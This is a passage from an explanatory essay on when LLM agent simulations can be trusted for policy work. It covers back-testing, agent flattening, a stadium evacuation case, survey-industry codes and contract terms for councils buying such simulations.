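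skill = 1 − (average error of the simulation / average error of the cheaper method)

Suppose the simulation is off by 3 points on average, the direct question by 2.5 and the average of earlier charges by 2. The simulation's skill is then −0.2 against the question and −0.5 against the average, so simulating ten thousand agents gives a less accurate forecast than either simpler method. The direct question can be hard to beat. In REFLEX, simulations did worse than a direct question with every model. A simulation that does worse may still contain useful information. In the *Nature* study, combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, and the analyst can check whether the same is true of her simulation and the statistical forecast.

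Comparing a simulation with measured results from one city is not enough. Even with ten policies, guessing the direction of each effect by coin toss will get at least eight right about once in 18 attempts. If the policies are congestion charges and eight of them reduced traffic, predicting a reduction every time will also get eight right. Direction alone is therefore a poor test when the policies usually work, and the analyst should give more weight to the size of the effects and the gaps between groups.

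### Policies without precedent

If the simulation passes the back-test on charges between £2 and £8, the council can have some confidence in its prediction for a £6 charge in a similar city. The council has much less reason to trust a prediction for a £40 charge, or for a ban on private cars, because the test doesn't measure how the agents' errors grow outside the tested range. Adding more past policies doesn't solve this, since they only include policies that some government was willing to try and someone was able to evaluate.

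The old relationships may also stop holding. Shao and colleagues cite the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that patterns observed under one policy can break down under another because people change their expectations and behaviour. Drivers who expect a £6 charge to be scrapped after the next election may wait it out. If the council bans cars for good, they may move house, which few people in the records of earlier charges did. The simple statistical forecast has the same weakness, so beating it would be weak evidence of a simulation's accuracy here.

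A failed back-test is more informative here than a passed one. If a simulation can't predict the effect of an ordinary charge, the council has no reason to believe its prediction about a ban. If it passes, the analyst can then test parts of the new policy separately, such as how people respond to full buses or to losing a parking space. But getting individual responses right doesn't guarantee the right overall effect. In the example of the two friends and their cafés, every individual choice matched, and the effect still went the wrong way.

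## Deciding what a simulation may be relied on for

A council may have to plan for a ban on private cars even if it can't back-test one. It could use a simulation of ten thousand agents to forecast the ban's effect, identify problems nobody had thought of, help design a survey, or narrow twelve proposals down to three. The last three uses need less accuracy than a forecast, but flattening can still spoil them.

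### A simulation that helped without forecasting

The best-documented case is the university emergency-preparedness team mentioned in the first section. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* follows five of its members from May 2024 to August 2025: two senior directors, the director for social media and two emergency specialists. Before the study, they had planned mostly by discussing the previous year's event.

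Researchers at Carnegie Mellon first showed the team 100 agents reacting online to a lockdown announcement. The team was worried about misinformation but didn't trust the result, because nobody could check it against what students write in private chats. So the researchers switched to the graduation ceremony, which happens in full view every year.

Specialists corrected each new version. When 500 agents all moved at the same speed, one specialist asked about people with disabilities. Another pointed out that families were missing. At the real ceremony in May 2025, relatives and friends made up more than half the crowd, and the worst congestion formed as students looked for them. The final version had about 13,000 agents, including families and volunteer coordinators. GPT-4.1 made the agents' decisions and wrote their messages, while ordinary software moved them through a model of the stadium.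 In the simulation, a routine exit took about 20 minutes, as it had in reality.

The team then compared emergency plans. In severe weather, moving the coordinators hardly changed how long it took 80% of the agents to get out, but opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut that time by 23%. The university is reviewing whether that exit is feasible. The team has already adopted two other changes, which one director described to the researchers as "process changes, not policy": coordinators learn to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones during a local threat, and procedures now differ by type of emergency.

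Much of the benefit came from the practitioners' corrections, which didn't require accurate agents. Nobody had mentioned families in the first interviews, but a crowd of students leaving alone made the omission obvious. The 23% does require accurate agents, because it is a forecast. The researchers could check the simulation only against a routine exit, and they acknowledge that fear might change how people coordinate. They describe how the team's trust in the routine exit extended to the emergencies, which explains why the team believed the simulation but doesn't show whether they were right to. The study also did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

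The researchers expect simulations to be most useful where practitioners can observe a routine situation, control what they want to change, and discuss the outcome in practical terms. A congestion charge meets all three conditions, so simulating one is worth trying, but the forecast still needs to be tested separately.

### Exploring and piloting

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that researchers can already use simulated people for exploratory studies and pilots (trial runs before a full study). A false lead does little harm at that stage. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, set nearly the same limit. Their task force for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) warns of serious risks if researchers use synthetic responses for more than clearly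 labelled pretests, pilots and exploration. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* likewise accepts models as tools for quickly testing hypotheses, provided researchers validate the output against human data.

Flattening limits even these uses. Suppose one driver in a hundred has an objection the council hasn't thought of. If 300 agents varied as people do, the chance that at least one would raise it would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. If the agents never depart from the common view, even ten thousand won't raise the objection. The council can follow up the objections agents raise, but it can't conclude there are no others.

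A pilot also helps researchers decide how many people to recruit. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, each group needs about

*n* = 16 × *σ*² / *d*²

people, where *σ* is the standard deviation. If drivers' trip values have a standard deviation of £4, detecting a difference of £1 takes 256 people per group. A pilot on agents with a standard deviation of £2 would suggest 64, and a real study of that size would have only a 29% chance of finding the difference. If the simulated difference were also twice the real one, like GPT-4's predicted effects in the *Nature* study of survey experiments, the formula would give 16. Researchers should therefore take the spread from real answers, even if those come from an older survey.

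Anthis and colleagues consider complete studies a later goal, and tests of large-scale policies among the hardest. They name five obstacles, all of which they think researchers can overcome:

- **Diversity:** simulated people are too alike.
- **Bias:** they are systematically inaccurate for particular groups.
- **Sycophancy:** they are too eager to please. GPT-4, for example, trusts other players more than people do.
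- **Alienness:** they can produce human-looking answers in ways no human would. Their personality traits, for instance, are more strongly correlated than people's.
- **Generalization:** they may fail in situations unlike those that researchers have tested.

Overcoming bias in this sense means portraying groups accurately, even when the result matches a stereotype. About 90% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies were men in 2024, so a model that portrayed half of them as women would be inaccurate. Most American pharmacists are now women, so a model that usually portrayed them as men would also be inaccurate.

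The proposed remedies for the first three obstacles include interviews, further training on human data, and asking the model to predict as an expert instead of playing a role. Anthis and colleagues concede that these may not solve the last two. This matters to the council because a charge the city has never had is a new situation. They also point out that an early version of the *Nature* study did not show how well GPT-4 predicted the effects that people failed to predict, where a simulation would be most valuable.

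### Ranking messages and policies

Political campaigns often have to choose between messages quickly. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, set conditions for using simulated focus groups in this work. If a party wants to learn how voters make sense of an issue by talking to each other, they require a human group, however low the stakes. If it only wants to compare messages, agents can help, with stricter requirements as the stakes rise:

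| What depends on the result | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | Agents prompted to play voters |
| Reversible choices, such as drafting answers to common questions | Agents based on data about real voters, preferably corrected by people |
| Paid advertising or targeting | Agents corrected by people, then tests on real voters before release |

In their invented example, simulated swing voters respond best to message A and show little interest in C. Real focus groups then respond most strongly to B and raise doubts about A that the agents had missed. The example explains the procedure but isn't evidence that it works. If the party drops C after the simulation, no real voter sees it, and flattened agents could easily fail to show that a message strongly appeals to a minority.

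Ranking is safer than forecasting only if the errors are similar for every option. Suppose the retired drivers, whose breaking points are spread evenly from £0 to £20, all drive in five days a week and never move a trip to another day. The council is choosing between charging £8 every weekday and charging £12 on two weekdays.

| Trips avoided per driver each week | Real people | Flattened agents, all at £10 |
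|---|---|---|
| £8 on five days | 2.0 | 0 |
| £12 on two days | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The agents would lead the council to choose the worse option.

Simulated groups also cost so little that a faction within a party can repeat them until it gets the result it wants. Novelli and colleagues call this "results shopping" and recommend that one team commission the simulation and another interpret it, that someone have the authority to demand a human group, and that outsiders audit high-stakes uses. They would prohibit using agents, however accurate, to design attacks aimed at another party's voters, discourage targeted groups from voting, or refine disinformation.

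Their matrix doesn't cover harm to public debate. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas she worries that leaders will ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public. If the simulated agents are flattened, voters would hear a more uniform version of their own opinions.

### Forecasting needs a realistic world

Li and Tao hold that agents alone are "not (yet) sufficient" for social simulation, however human they seem. They attribute the opposing view, that realistic individuals would naturally produce a realistic society, to Anthis and colleagues. That is a little unfair, because Anthis and colleagues mainly discuss replacing research participants, who often answer alone. But none of the five obstacles they identify concerns the world in which the agents act.

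Li and Tao want builders to specify that world with separate rules for what each agent can see, who acts at each moment, and how those actions change the environment. Many simulations skip the first rule and put the policy in every agent's prompt, so everyone knows about the congestion charge immediately, however varied their personas are. In a real city, some drivers would learn of it from their first bill. If 30% of drivers haven't heard of the charge in its first week, and 20% of the others stop driving, traffic falls by 14% instead of 20%.

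One objection to explicit rules is that they bring back the rigidity of older models and reduce the language model to describing a fixed process. Li and Tao reply convincingly that without such rules, the same assumptions end up in prompts and software settings, where they are harder to find. Still, a well-specified world isn't enough. In REFLEX, language-model agents often reversed effects that fixed decision rules reproduced in the same worlds.

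### Forecasting who gains and who loses

For Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, accuracy would not be enough to justify a simulation. An accurate model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government design better services, or help it deport more people. They set three preconditions:

- Policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical results.
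- The people simulated should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and should be able to challenge its interpretation.
- The official record should show who made each important choice, and whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation.

Their most far-reaching claim is that marginalized groups have no independent ground truth, because discriminatory policies shaped the historical data. In the invented city, for example, few residents of one outer district take the bus to work, because no bus runs before six. A simulation fitted to their journeys might correctly predict that they will keep driving after the charge begins. But if the council concluded that these residents don't want buses and cut the service, next year's data would seem to confirm that conclusion.

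Past behaviour is a poor guide to what people need, even when the records are accurate, but a simulation can still be tested against what people say about themselves. Wang and colleagues compared models with what members of 16 identity groups wrote about themselves. Luo and colleagues also require validation against "community-reported experience", which only makes sense if such reports can show that a simulation is wrong. But they go too far in treating every disagreement with those reports as a failure of the model. A driver who says she would never pay £8 to drive into the centre may pay it, and a camera at the edge of the centre can show whether she drives in.

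One could reply that surveys and older methods misrepresent these groups too. Novelli and colleagues note that focus groups typically have six to ten people and tend to attract those with flexible schedules, such as retirees and students. One of the emergency specialists said that planning exercises usually involve a "blank human" whom nobody knows anything about. A fair assessment would therefore compare the simulation with the method the council would otherwise use.

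Simulated agents can hide how little anyone knows about a group. If a survey includes 25 wheelchair users, the margin of error for a percentage can be about 20 points either way, so a council can see that it should be careful. A company could generate 2,500 agents who use wheelchairs and report a margin of 2 points without surveying any more wheelchair users. Surveys also have hidden errors, for example when people with less time don't respond, but researchers can only add respondents by finding more people.

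### Matching the tests to the use

The last column of this table names the requirements that come from published sources. The other requirements follow from the evidence and calculations in this and earlier sections.

| Use | Flattening | Robustness | Validation | Requirements from sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding overlooked scenarios | Count the distinct scenarios; don't treat silence as agreement | Collect scenarios from several models and prompts | People who know the setting judge each scenario | Practitioners' judgment: *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* |
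| Piloting a study | Take the spread from real answers | Reword the questions and run them again | Run the full study with people | Human study afterwards: Anthis and colleagues |
| Ranking options | Check the ranking within each group, and the spread near any cutoff | The order stays the same across prompts and models | Test the leading options on people before a costly decision | Human test when stakes are high: Novelli and colleagues |
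| Forecasting the size of an effect | Compare mean and variance with people's, overall and by group | The size stays within a preset limit | Pass a back-test and beat cheaper methods | Overall mean and variance: Wu and colleagues; preset limit: Ye and colleagues |
| Forecasting who gains and loses | Compare the variance within groups and the gaps between them with people's | The gap in effects between groups stays within a preset limit | Back-test that gap, and have an independent party check the results against affected people's accounts | Independent check and people's accounts: Luo and colleagues |

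A finding that earns only SILICA's "exploratory" grade may be enough for the first row, but not for the last two.

No single passing score suits every decision, and Rothschild and colleagues deliberately set none. The council can compare the simulation's usual error with the gap between the forecast and the point at which its decision would change. Suppose the charge is worthwhile if it reduces traffic by at least 5 percentage points, and the simulation was never off by more than 3 points in a broad back-test. A forecast of 9 points supports the charge because even a reduction of 6 would be enough, but a forecast of 6 doesn't because the real reduction could be 3.

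### What guidance and professional standards require

Official guidance on models is more general. Luo and colleagues refer decision-makers to *Using Models for Policymaking*, an EU publication from 2023 about the questions to ask when someone presents a simulation model. Rules on synthetic respondents come mainly from the survey industry.

AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) states that AI-generated responses are not research participants, and that researchers should not use words such as "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI. A council therefore could not announce "a survey of 10,000 drivers" if all of them were agents. Researchers must disclose how they generated the responses, how many came from people, and the limitations of their AI tools, but an honestly labelled simulation can still be badly flattened. The code also requires methods that suit the research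 question, though it leaves best-practice recommendations to other publications.

Rothschild and colleagues offer more guidance on quality. They ask whether the model does the intended task, how well it does it, whether small changes in the setup alter the result, and whether repeated runs agree. Flattened agents can give very consistent results across runs, so agreement between runs should never be the only test. The task force also warns against relying only on language models to evaluate other language models' work.

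The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) and the research association ESOMAR revised their joint code in 2025. It is mandatory for ESOMAR's members, and more than 60 associations endorse it, according to Daily Research News Online's *ESOMAR Code Gets Major Overhaul* (2025). Under the code, researchers must disclose gaps in their work and the extent of human oversight, and tell the public if they used synthetic data (Research World, *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*). The code also covers clients (ICC, *Marketing and advertising*), so a council that commissions research can't leave all responsibility to the seller. A new edition of ISO 20252, the international standard for such research, was due in May 2026 and would cover AI, according to Research World's *World Standards Day 2025*.

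The Insights Association's *Code in Action* warns that research participants may not expect their answers to contribute to simulated respondents, and advises researchers to explain such uses clearly when asking for consent.

### What a buyer should demand in writing

These standards and papers already supply several terms for a contract. The seller should provide:

- a description of how it generated the responses and how many real people's answers it used, in line with AAPOR's disclosure rules;
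- evidence that those people consented, following the advice of the Insights Association;
- the rules and logs of the simulated world, as Li and Tao recommend;
- the name of an independent validator and a list of what the model can't represent, as Luo and colleagues propose.

The evidence on flattening and policy effects adds further terms:

- the variance within each relevant group and the gaps between groups, next to the human figures;
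- the policy effect in every version the seller ran, including the unfavourable ones;
- the results of every back-test, with the errors of a direct question to the model and a simple statistical forecast;
- the exact model version, and new tests whenever it changes;
- the decisions for which the council should not use the results.

A seller may refuse to reveal how its agents work. Luo and colleagues note that many commercial platforms use proprietary agents and offer limited support for rigorous calibration or for measuring uncertainty. The council can still test such a product from the outside. It could ask 250 lower-paid and 250 higher-paid drivers what a trip into the centre is worth to them, keep the answers secret, and have the seller predict the full distribution for each group. If the answers were roughly bell-shaped, the standard error of each group's variance would be about 9% of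 that variance, so the council could easily detect agents with only a third of the real variance. It would still need a back-test to find out whether the agents respond to a charge as people do.
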